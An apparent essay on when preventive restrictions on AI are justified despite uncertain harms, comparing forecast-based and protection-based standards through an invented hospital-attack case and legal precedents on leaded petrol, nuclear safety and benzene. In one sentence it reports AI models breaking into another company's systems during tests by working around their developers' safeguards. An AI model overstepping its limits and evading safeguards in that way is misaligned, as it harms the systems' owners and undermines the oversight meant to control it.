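# Justifying preventive restrictions on AI when harms are rare, unprecedented or hard to forecast

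## What a preventive restriction is, and two ways to justify one

A preventive restriction on AI is a legal or company rule that limits building, releasing or using an AI system before the feared harm has occurred. For example, a government may ban a use, or a developer may hold back a model it has already trained. Under liability, by contrast, a court orders compensation only after someone has been harmed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds as a reason that the threat of paying damages later does not give companies the right incentives.

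A restriction is preventive if it binds the developer of an AI system before that system has injured anybody. A rule for a new chatbot can therefore be preventive even if older chatbots have injured people.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restrictions on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions on demonstrated ones, because nobody yet has clear evidence that the harm will occur, or occur in the predicted form. They add that limits on release burden companies because others might misuse their tools, and deprive the public of the tools' benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people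 exposed to serious harm.

There are two ways to justify early action. One is to forecast that harm is likely. The other is to appeal to the protection that people exposed to the possible harm need, which does not require that forecast.

### Forms of restriction

The most direct form of preventive restriction is a ban. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and manipulative or deceptive techniques, among other things. Violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

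A licence changes the default so that the developer may not proceed until an authority agrees. Amodei's proposals for US legislation come close to this. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a system in which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test new frontier models (the most capable ones), and regulators could block commercial release, and even training or internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable. This power to block is a little weaker than a licence, because the developer could go ahead if the regulator did nothing.

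Delayed release means holding back a finished model for a time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Limited access restricts who can use a system or what they can use it for. Mathur describes an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. The company may use the model for security and safety work as soon as it has cleared the model for internal use.

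A pause in training is the earliest of these restrictions, since it applies before there is a model to release. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

Most of these examples are company rules, which hold only as long as the company keeps to them. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The post accepts that some delay took place, because the company had already disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection is therefore mainly about who can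 check such a pause and who can end it, and a statute can give both powers to someone other than the company.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. That capability is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely the harm is. Exposure is who the hazard can reach, how many they are and how often it can reach them. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide to terms from the study of natural and industrial disasters, defines exposure by location, as the situation of people and property in hazard-prone areas. A network connection exposes a hospital to software attacks much as standing on a flood plain exposes a house to floods. The guide treats vulnerability separately, as whatever makes exposed people or property more susceptible to harm. Two hospitals may be equally exposed, but one is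 more vulnerable if it runs old, unpatched software.

A harm is the injury itself, such as surgeons being unable to operate because the records are gone. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its severity.

These distinctions matter because each concept requires different evidence. Testers can establish the hazard by running the model against a copy of a hospital network. Officials can count the connected hospitals and their patients. But estimating the risk also requires some view of how often attackers will try and how often they will succeed, which neither task provides.

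Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers and governments change the odds of an AI disaster by what they do, so AI development is not like a throw of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, as he seems to be at least in part, an estimate of "the risk from AI" is incomplete unless it states which safeguards it assumes. The estimate also has to account for what would happen without the model. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the amount that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies, which is the only part a regulator can affect by delaying one model.

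Deep uncertainty is a state of knowledge in which informed people cannot agree on probabilities, or on the list of possible outcomes, so it differs from both high risk and low risk. Winning a lottery jackpot is very improbable but not deeply uncertain, because anyone can work out the odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that experts or interested parties may not know or may not agree on: how the system works, which probabilities to attach to its key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. The first two undermine forecasts. The third is a dispute about what people want, which can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel likewise hold that probabilities cannot handle doubt about a model's structure or expert disagreement over probabilities, and they regard uncertainties of this kind as more important than those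 that probabilities can handle.

Much of this applies to AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, who call the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain". Their plausible scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau near present capabilities to dramatic acceleration. Not every AI harm is deeply uncertain, though, because some happen often enough to be counted.

### Rare, unprecedented and hard-to-forecast harms

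A rare harm has a low chance per use or per year, whether or not it has happened before. An unprecedented harm is of a kind that has never happened, so it has no past frequency. The probability of a hard-to-forecast harm shifts faster than anyone can measure it, because systems, users or defences change. The three call for different remedies, though people often use the terms interchangeably. More data helps with a rare harm and helps less with one whose probability keeps shifting, but there is no such data for a harm that has never occurred.

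A harm can be rare without being unprecedented or hard to forecast. One possible example comes from a lawsuit mentioned in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. Megan Garcia sued for wrongful death after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.ai's role-playing chatbot, died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle in January 2026, but the settlement did not establish what caused his death. If chatbots do contribute to such deaths, the harm has a precedent, and the known cases are few compared with the number of people who use chatbots. Investigators could in principle count cases and estimate a rate, as long as the product and its users stayed much the same.

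AI-assisted fraud is hard to forecast, even though it is neither rare nor new. Bengio and colleagues find that it is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence are limited. Fraudsters also change their methods as their tools and other people's filters improve.

An epidemic started by a novice who made the pathogen with an AI system's help has all three features. Its chance in any one year is presumably low, it has never happened, and its probability changes with each new model and each new defence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose tighter controls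 on those later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic biology products. An estimate made before such screening began would soon be out of date.

The word "presumably" matters in that example because calling a harm rare when it has never happened is a forecast, with no past cases to count. An unprecedented harm can also suddenly gain a precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal cybersecurity tests, working around the safeguards their developers had imposed. Anyone assessing the chance of a similar break-in now has at least one case to start from.

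### When to act, and how far to go

Any power to restrict raises two questions. The first is what somebody must find before using it, and that finding is the trigger. The second is how far the measure may then go, meaning how long it may last, whom it may bind and which uses it may stop.

Many AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments" with this structure, promising to take certain actions (the measure) once a model meets certain conditions (the trigger). Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same structure. The trigger is a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, and the measure is a wait of 60 to 90 days before the model may contribute to research on improving future models. The trigger doesn't require a finding that harm is likely, but the measure is short and stops only one kind of work.

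Debate goes wrong when people treat evidence that a harm is severe or likely as enough to justify a particular restriction. Showing that a harm would be catastrophic does not show that a ban is better than a filter. Similarly, it is close to certain that some people will use language models to write fraudulent emails, but hardly anyone concludes that governments should ban language models.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan's sharpest challenge to advocates of strong intervention is to ask what limits they would accept. They ask whether advocates would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, require approval for each release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. If advocates cannot name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect their demands to grow as AI capabilities advance. An advocate could answer by capping a restriction's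 duration or scope without changing what triggers it.

### The forecast standard and the protection standard

The forecast standard is the view that a restriction is justified only if harm, or a significant risk of it, has been shown to be likely enough. As an argument it runs:

1. The system can cause a serious harm, and people are exposed to it.
2. **Evidence shows that the harm, or a significant risk of it, is likely enough if nobody restricts the system.**
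3. The restriction would make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. The restriction's costs are in proportion to the protection it gives, and no less restrictive alternative would protect about as well.
5. Therefore the restriction is justified.

On the protection standard, a restriction is justified if it is necessary or desirable to protect the people exposed, without a prior finding that harm is likely. The argument becomes:

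1. The system can cause a serious harm, and people are exposed to it.
2. **Restricting the system is necessary or desirable to protect those people, whether or not anyone has first shown that the harm is likely.**
3. The restriction would make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. The restriction's costs are in proportion to the protection it gives, and no less restrictive alternative would protect about as well.
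5. Therefore the restriction is justified.

The two arguments differ only in the second premise, which states what triggers the restriction. Both need a real hazard, a measure that works and a limit on how far the measure goes.

A defender of the forecast standard can count a one-in-a-thousand chance as "likely enough" when the harm is very large. One way to set the required chance is to use the break-even probability, at which a restriction's expected benefit equals its drawbacks. The standard rules out a restriction if nobody has shown that the chance of harm reaches the required level.

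The protection standard has a precedent for its wording in the US Atomic Energy Act. It resembles the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious possible harm before science has settled whether the harm will occur. Its difficulty is the opposite of the forecast standard's. Critics will ask how anyone can judge protection desirable with no idea how likely the harm is. If the judgement depends on an unstated guess at that likelihood, the protection standard looks like the forecast standard with a lower threshold. If it doesn't depend on likelihood at all, almost any imaginable hazard will satisfy the second premise, and only the fourth will limit restrictions. Defenders therefore need another basis for the judgement, such as the severity of the harm, or the fact that the people exposed did not choose the danger and cannot avoid it.

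They do have the advantage that we can know the third premise is true without knowing how likely the harm is. A fire door, for example, slows a fire by about as much whether fires in the building are common or very rare.

Few writers on AI hold either standard in pure form. The legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire would derive legal duties from the interests that AI can threaten, namely privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. That is close to the protection standard, though the article opens with harms that have already happened. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the forecast standard but grant that precaution is sometimes warranted.

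### The hospital-network case

An invented case makes the two standards easier to compare. A developer wants to release a new AI model to the public, and a regulator can delay the release by six months. The delay would cost $2 billion in lost benefits, but it would halve the chance of an attack on hospital networks that would cost $500 billion. Competent forecasters estimate the chance of an attack without the delay at anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, and none can persuade the others.

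All of these figures are invented, but the setting is more realistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals among the under-defended systems that AI-assisted attacks will put at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they warn that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and they would rather put the effort into finding and fixing the hospitals' weaknesses. The regulator in the case therefore has to consider a rival policy as well as a disputed number. The patients an attack would hurt have no say in when the developer releases its model, and most of the people who would lose six months of its benefits have no wish to attack anyone.

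## Restricting because harm is forecast as likely

The forecast standard requires evidence that harm, or a significant risk of it, is likely enough to justify a restriction, but it doesn't specify a probability. A regulator who adopts it still has to decide what "likely" means and how high the probability must be.

### Three meanings of "likely"

Under the probable-harm test, a harm is likely if its chance is above 50%, as in everyday speech.

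Under the expected-harm test, a regulator multiplies the probability of the harm by its severity and checks whether the result is large enough to justify the restriction's burden. A restriction can therefore pass the test even if the harm has only a 1% chance of happening, provided the loss would be huge.

Under the probable-risk test, a significant risk must be more likely than not to exist. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that a cracked bridge has at least a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing this year. That risk would meet the test even though the bridge probably won't collapse. A plurality of the US Supreme Court used a test of this kind in its 1980 decision on benzene in workplaces.

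The tests give different results in the hospital-network case. Suppose the forecasters disagree because they don't know whether the model can get past a typical hospital's defences. If it can, the chance of an attack is 1 in 50, and if it can't, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The regulator treats any chance of 1 in 100 or more as a significant risk. As before, the delay costs $2 billion and halves the chance of an attack.

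At first the regulator is 45% sure that the model can do it, and an attack would cost $500 billion. Later, new tests make her 60% sure, but hospitals have improved their backups, so an attack would cost $300 billion. The overall chance of an attack is roughly her confidence multiplied by 2%, because an attack is very unlikely if the model can't do it.

| Test | 45% sure, $500 billion loss | 60% sure, $300 billion loss |
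|---|---|---|
| Probable harm: the chance of an attack is above 50% | Release (0.9%) | Release (1.2%) |
| Expected harm: the delay saves more than $2 billion on average | Delay ($2.25 billion) | Release ($1.8 billion) |
| Probable risk: she is more than 50% sure of a significant risk | Release (45%) | Delay (60%) |

The probable-harm test rules out the delay both times, and it would rule out almost any restriction aimed at a rare catastrophe. The other two tests give different results because they treat the quality of the evidence and the size of the loss differently. A regulator using expected harm treats a 0.9% chance calculated from thousands of past cases the same as a 0.9% chance that comes from weighing two guesses. A regulator using probable risk considers how good the evidence is, but if she falls short of 50% confidence, she reaches the same decision whether the loss would be $500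 billion or $50 trillion.

### Leaded petrol and the words "will endanger"

American judges considered much the same distinctions in a dispute over lead in petrol. Refiners had added lead compounds since 1923 to stop engines knocking, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained them. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA concluded that lead from exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children. It ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

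Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other manufacturers and refiners sued. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw the rules out, but the full court reheard the case and upheld them five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Both sides agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, and that exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But nobody had firm proof that lead from exhausts was injuring the public, partly because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and lead from every source mixes in the blood.

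The manufacturers argued that EPA needed proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that endangering people means threatening them with harm, even if no injury ever follows. A hurricane, for example, can endanger a town and then leave it undamaged. He also compared the wording with another section of the Act, which let EPA list a pollutant for national air standards only if it had "an adverse effect" on health. Because that section referred to actual harm and the fuels section referred to danger, Wright concluded that Congress wanted EPA to act on fuels before harm occurred.

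Ethyl also argued that exhaust lead had to be dangerous "in and of itself" before EPA could regulate it. Wright replied with an example in which exhaust lead alone would give a person a harmless blood level of 30 micrograms per 100 grams, and food would add another 30. The total of 60 is a definite threat to health, yet on Ethyl's reading EPA could regulate neither source. A regulator who considers only the marginal risk of each new AI model has a similar problem if many models each add a little risk.

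Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to set a fixed probability and treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm and a large chance of a smaller one can both count. Wright relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where several communities got their drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the waste caused cancer. The court there still found that the waste endangered health, though it gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate stop. Wright concluded from this that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

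The *Ethyl* decision thus rejects the probable-harm test and follows the logic of expected harm, though the court put no numbers on what it weighed. The majority let EPA act with less certainty that a significant risk existed than the probable-risk test would require. EPA could not rely on "hunches or wild guesses" and had to justify its conclusions rationally, but it could draw them from trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections.

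Wright accepted such evidence because better evidence might come too late. The feared effects would take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and Americans had lived with exhaust lead at then-current levels for 20 years at most. Lead was in everyone's air, so researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically poison volunteers to get results sooner.

In one experiment, volunteer prisoners spent 23 hours a day in a chamber with about twice the lead found in the most polluted city air. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms to 37 in 18 weeks, while a control group on the same diet showed no significant change. The manufacturers objected that even these men had not reached 40 micrograms, the level EPA used as a warning. Wright observed that they were objecting to the experiment ending before it poisoned anyone.

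### The dissents

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, rejected the majority's separation of risks from facts. He argued that the only convincing proof of potential harm is what has already happened, in practical use or in the laboratory. He wrote that professional gamblers work out odds from facts, and that EPA was speculating to the extent that it went beyond the facts. He accepted that EPA could consider other sources of lead, but he wanted it to trace a measurable amount of lead from exhausts into people's blood and then show that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

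Wilkey also stressed that every other government department EPA consulted had criticised the agency's original health case. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare found "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol was harming the general public. EPA then relied on newer studies that, in Wilkey's view, outsiders had no proper chance to challenge.

Judge George MacKinnon took a middle position. He agreed that the Act gave EPA strong precautionary powers, but he wanted the danger, whether present or future, to have a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact". He would have sent the rules back to EPA for another attempt.

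Wilkey argued that because Congress had told EPA to consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence, it must have wanted a decision based on that evidence alone. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) called this reading overextended, since a duty to consider certain evidence does not rule out relying on other things too. Congress had also dropped a House draft that would have required EPA to make specific findings from such evidence.

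Wilkey is right that a risk estimate with no facts behind it is worthless, but the majority didn't claim otherwise, and it reviewed the blood-lead studies at length. They disagreed about what should happen when evidence is missing for one of the steps between car exhaust and illness. Wilkey thought the missing step defeated EPA's case, while the majority let EPA rely on expert judgement to fill the gap. Tests on an AI model leave the same kind of gap, because somebody still has to judge how many attackers would use the model against real hospitals.

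### How the precedent stands in 2026

In 1977 Congress made the statutory test easier to meet by changing the wording for vehicle emissions from pollution "which endangers" health to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court said that Congress did this to approve the *Ethyl* decision.

More recently, however, the Supreme Court removed one of the grounds for *Ethyl*. The *Ethyl* majority said that EPA's reading of "will endanger" deserved great deference, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. Wright also called EPA's reading "the correct one", and he argued for it from the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and from the rest of the Act, which a judge can still do without deferring to the agency. *Loper Bright* is about what statutes mean, and it does not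 stop judges from giving an agency some latitude when they review its assessment of evidence.

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger. It withdrew that finding in February 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power to set national climate policy. It adds that the vehicle rules are futile, because ending all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

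EPA repealed the 2009 finding without making a new finding that harm is unlikely. It had proposed an alternative argument that disputed the climate science but left it out of the final rule. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) object in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal still depends on the scientific conclusion that the emissions are too small to matter.

The repeal is in force while the courts consider it. *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (Mondaq) reports that health and environmental groups have sued, as has a coalition of states and cities. On 5 October 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the repeal during a separate challenge by young plaintiffs (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), but that decision did not settle whether the repeal is lawful. In June, the same court upheld a contested health rule, EPA's limits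 on soot, rejecting a claim by industry groups and Republican-led states that the agency lacked the power to issue them (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

None of this overturns *Ethyl*'s account of danger as probability combined with severity. An agency's more immediate problem is whether an old statute covers a new hazard. An agency that tried to restrict AI models under general language in a 1970s statute could expect the objection that the statute doesn't cover the hazard, which EPA now raises against its own earlier finding.

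### The break-even probability

Wright's rule that the required risk falls as the harm grows can be made exact. Let *p* be the chance of the harm without the restriction, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *r* the share of the risk that the restriction removes, and *C* the restriction's cost. On average the restriction saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It breaks even when this saving equals *C*, and solving for *p* gives:

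**break-even probability = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)**

If the loss doubles, the required probability halves.

In the original hospital-network case, with amounts in billions of dollars, the break-even probability is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 0.008, or 0.8%. The forecasters' estimates run from 0.001% to 2%. At the lowest estimate the delay saves $2.5 million on average, and at the highest it saves $5 billion. Since 0.8% lies inside that range, the forecast doesn't establish whether the delay is worth its cost.

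Averaging the estimates doesn't help much either. The ordinary average of the lowest and the highest is about 1%, which favours the delay. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, is about 0.045%, which favours release. The regulator's decision would depend on which average it used. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe also differ enormously, so averaging them raises the same problem.

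Forecasters who disagree about the probability of harm can still agree on what to do when the break-even probability falls outside the range of their forecasts. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 4%, and even the most worried forecaster would have to allow the release. If the delay cost $2 million instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 125,000, and even the least worried forecaster would support the delay. Agreement is easiest when the restriction is very cheap or removes very little of the risk.

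EPA's futility argument is about *r*, the share of the risk that a rule removes. If that share is close enough to zero, the break-even probability rises above 100% and no forecast can justify the rule. But a small share of a very large loss may still be worth preventing. If a $10 trillion loss were certain, a rule that removed a thousandth of it would save $10 billion. EPA took roughly this view in 2009, when it put the vehicles' share of global greenhouse-gas emissions at 4.3% and reasoned that contributors to the problem must do their part even if their shares are small.

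The formula is risk-neutral, so it equates a certain cost of $2 billion with a 1 in 250 chance of losing $500 billion. Many people would pay more than $2 billion to avoid that chance. A regulator who followed maximin would compare only the worst outcome of each option, and so would not need probabilities.

### What the standard is good for

If a regulator has to estimate how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and how much delaying one model would reduce the risk, critics can say which estimate they think is wrong. They can't do this if she says only that the model is dangerous. Her forecasts also leave a record, so people can later check whether her office tends to overestimate.

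Common units also let regulators compare policies. Suppose the regulator could spend the same $2 billion on repairing hospital software, and this would remove 80% of the risk, whereas the delay would remove half. The repairs would break even at a 0.5% chance of attack, and they would be a better choice than the delay at any estimate of that chance.

The standard also guards against restrictions driven by fear, and against officials who use fear to get something they want for other reasons. EPA had a second reason to remove lead from petrol, which was that lead was incompatible with the new catalytic converters. During the rule-making, Merlin DuVal, a senior health official, complained that EPA had already decided on other grounds and now wanted to know whether it could cite public health to bring the date forward. Whether or not he was being fair, requiring an agency to show the health risk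 makes it harder to use public health in this way.

### When nobody has a forecast

The standard's main drawback is that it lets a developer go ahead when nobody can produce a credible forecast. The argument for restriction then fails at its second premise, just as it would if someone had shown that the chance of harm was negligible.

Scientists questioned the safety of leaded petrol from the beginning, for example, yet refiners sold it for fifty years while the question remained unsettled. The D.C. Circuit noted that much of the relevant evidence did not exist until EPA started its own research. For most of that time, ignorance had the same practical effect as a finding that leaded petrol was safe. A manufacturer can also profit from staying ignorant, because a study that finds a danger provides the evidence of likely harm needed to justify a restriction.

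Defenders of the forecast standard can fairly reply that a regulator without evidence must still either restrict the system or allow it, and that restricting it treats a missing forecast as a forecast of danger. If the hospital model would have helped doctors catch cancers earlier, some patients would die because of that mistake and the six-month delay it caused, though they would be harder to identify than the victims of an attack. Defenders can add that a government can fund research and require tests to produce the missing forecast without first restricting anything. The standard also doesn't demand proof, since a rough estimate is enough if even its low end is above the break-even probability.

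The reply shows that no default is neutral, but not that release is the better default. The better default depends on which mistake is worse and which is easier to undo, and a six-month delay is easier to undo than an attack. The suggestion to make a forecast works well for lead, because researchers could measure it in people's blood and compare those who lived near a highway with those who lived further away. It works less well for an AI model, because misuse would depend on attackers who haven't tried the model yet.

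Defenders could instead demand less evidence, as the judges did in *Reserve Mining*, where a reasonable medical concern based on an unproved theory was enough. But those judges never found that cancer was probable or estimated its probability. The less evidence a defender demands, the more the decision depends on the severity of the harm and the people exposed to it, and the less it depends on a forecast.

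## Restricting because exposed people need protection

A regulator may not know how likely an attack on hospitals is but still know what it would do and which patients it would hurt. The protection standard lets her act on that knowledge. American nuclear law has similarly let a regulator impose safety rules for more than seventy years without first finding that an accident is likely.

### The wording of the Atomic Energy Act

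The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers both military and civilian uses of nuclear material. Section 161(b) lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, set standards for the possession and use of materials such as uranium and plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation* quotes the section as allowing any standards the NRC "may deem necessary or desirable to promote the common defense and security or ...".

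The clause lets the NRC act on its own judgement of what protection requires, without having to estimate the chance of an accident. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the Act provides for hearings and court review in many cases, so that judgement can be challenged. In March 2026 that page still described the power in terms of what is "necessary or desirable", and listed as the latest amendment the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which covers fusion machines and the agency's workforce, among other things.

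Congress made the general finding of danger itself. In the Act's opening sections, reproduced in the United States Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014), it declared that the government must regulate nuclear materials to protect public health and safety. It also referred to the "necessity for protection against possible interstate damage" from nuclear facilities, which required only that damage be possible. Nobody had a record of commercial accidents from which to calculate a rate, because Congress had kept the production of nuclear fuel as a government monopoly since 1946 and was only now opening the industry to private companies.

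### What the regulator has to show

Without a finding on how likely the harm is, a regulator still has to establish four things, including the hazard and the exposure. In the hospital-network case, she can establish the hazard by running tests on a copy of the network and the exposure by counting hospitals and patients.

She also has to show that the measure would protect those patients. A six-month delay helps if hospitals use the time to repair their software, but it may only postpone the attack if they do nothing.

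Finally, she must justify how long the delay lasts and how much it covers. Without a reliable forecast, she can't calculate when the harm from another month's delay would outweigh the benefit, so she has to base the length on something else. If the software's maker needs five months to write, test and install a repair, she has a reason to choose six months but no obvious reason to choose two years. She must also explain why she is delaying the whole model if the developer could release it with its hacking abilities switched off.

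### Necessary and desirable measures

A measure that improves protection is desirable, but it is necessary only if protection would be inadequate without it. The regulator must therefore decide how much protection is enough before calling a measure necessary.

Suppose she decides that every emergency department must be able to keep treating patients during a network attack. She finds that 300 hospitals can't do this because they have no offline copies of their records, and making copies would take five months. The developer has tried to stop the model from helping attackers, but testers get around its filters within a day. The delay is then necessary, because without it the model would be available before those hospitals could keep treating emergency patients during an attack.

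Now suppose every hospital already has offline copies. An attack would still force hospitals to cancel routine operations, and six more months of repairs would reduce cancellations. The delay is desirable, but the hospitals already meet the level of protection she chose.

Third, the developer's filters may work. The delay would then be unnecessary even if many hospitals are unprepared, because the filters already protect them and are less restrictive. She might still want the delay as a second layer of defence in case someone defeats the filters.

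She can reach each of these conclusions without choosing between the forecasts of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50, but they depend heavily on the level of protection she picked. If she had required every hospital to withstand every conceivable attack, she could have called almost any restriction necessary.

### Adequate protection, and the cost of going further

For nuclear plants, section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress didn't define "adequate", and the NRC spent years in dispute over whether cost should affect what counted as adequate.

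The dispute concerned "backfitting", which means ordering changes to a plant that already has a licence. Engineers keep finding ways to make reactors safer, so the NRC has to decide which improvements the owners of older plants must install. By the early 1980s, a presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had said that the existing rule had not made the NRC consider older plants systematically, while others had complained that unnecessary backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule under which it would generally order a backfit only if the change would substantially increase protection and the benefit justified the cost.

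The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the Act never lets the NRC consider cost when it decides on backfits. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument without dissent but still threw out the rule. The two judges who wrote opinions, Mikva and Williams (1987), agreed that the NRC may demand more than adequate protection and may consider cost when it does so.

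Judge Abner Mikva wrote for the court that the NRC must ensure adequate protection whatever it costs the owners, both when it decides what counts as adequate and when it applies that standard to a particular plant. Section 161 permits safety measures beyond that level but doesn't require them, so the NRC may weigh their costs against their benefits. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had told the judges that it would consider cost whenever it revised the meaning of adequate protection.

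Mikva noted that section 182(a) refers only to health and safety, and that Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws when it wanted them. He also relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case in which unions feared that regulators would be unable to refuse an operating licence once a company had spent heavily on building the plant. The Court answered that regulators could not consider that spending when deciding whether to grant the licence.

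Mikva's clearest argument came from a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, which held that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The need for electricity may be a reason to accept a danger, but it doesn't reduce it. A regulator who confuses need with safety might tell people living near a plant that it is adequately safe when she means that its benefits justify the risk to them.

Judge Stephen Williams thought that Mikva did not need to discuss adequate protection at such length, since the parties agreed about it. But the NRC adopted the distinction, and it says its amended 1988 rule excludes cost when the agency is ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports that the D.C. Circuit found the amended rule valid on its face.

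Measures are necessary, in the sense used above, if adequate protection requires them, and any further measures are at most desirable. The statute doesn't use the words as consistently. Section 161(i), which covers the design, location and operation of nuclear facilities, lets the NRC impose what it deems "necessary" and doesn't mention "desirable", but Mikva also read it as a power to go beyond adequate protection.

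If a hospital regulator worked under the same law and found the delay necessary for adequate protection, she could not count its $2 billion cost against it. That rule goes further than the protection standard, which still requires costs to be proportionate to the protection. It may also give regulators a reason to set the level of "adequate" protection low, because they must impose every measure needed to reach it, at any price. A regulator who set it low because of cost couldn't admit it. Mikva accepted that adequate protection almost certainly leaves some risk, so the NRC has room to set a low level.

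### The benzene limit

The U.S. Supreme Court considered similar wording in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), and several justices concluded that it required a finding about risk. The wording comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, the Secretary of Labor must also choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes these standards on the Secretary's behalf.

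In 1978 OSHA cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is a component of petrol and a common industrial solvent. OSHA had good evidence that it causes leukaemia, but almost all the evidence came from people who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. One group of Turkish shoemakers, for example, had worked in air containing 150 to 650 parts per million.

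Only one study suggested that benzene was dangerous below 10 parts per million. Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when it would have expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene. The researchers didn't think the study proved a link.

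OSHA did not estimate the risk at 10 parts per million. Its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

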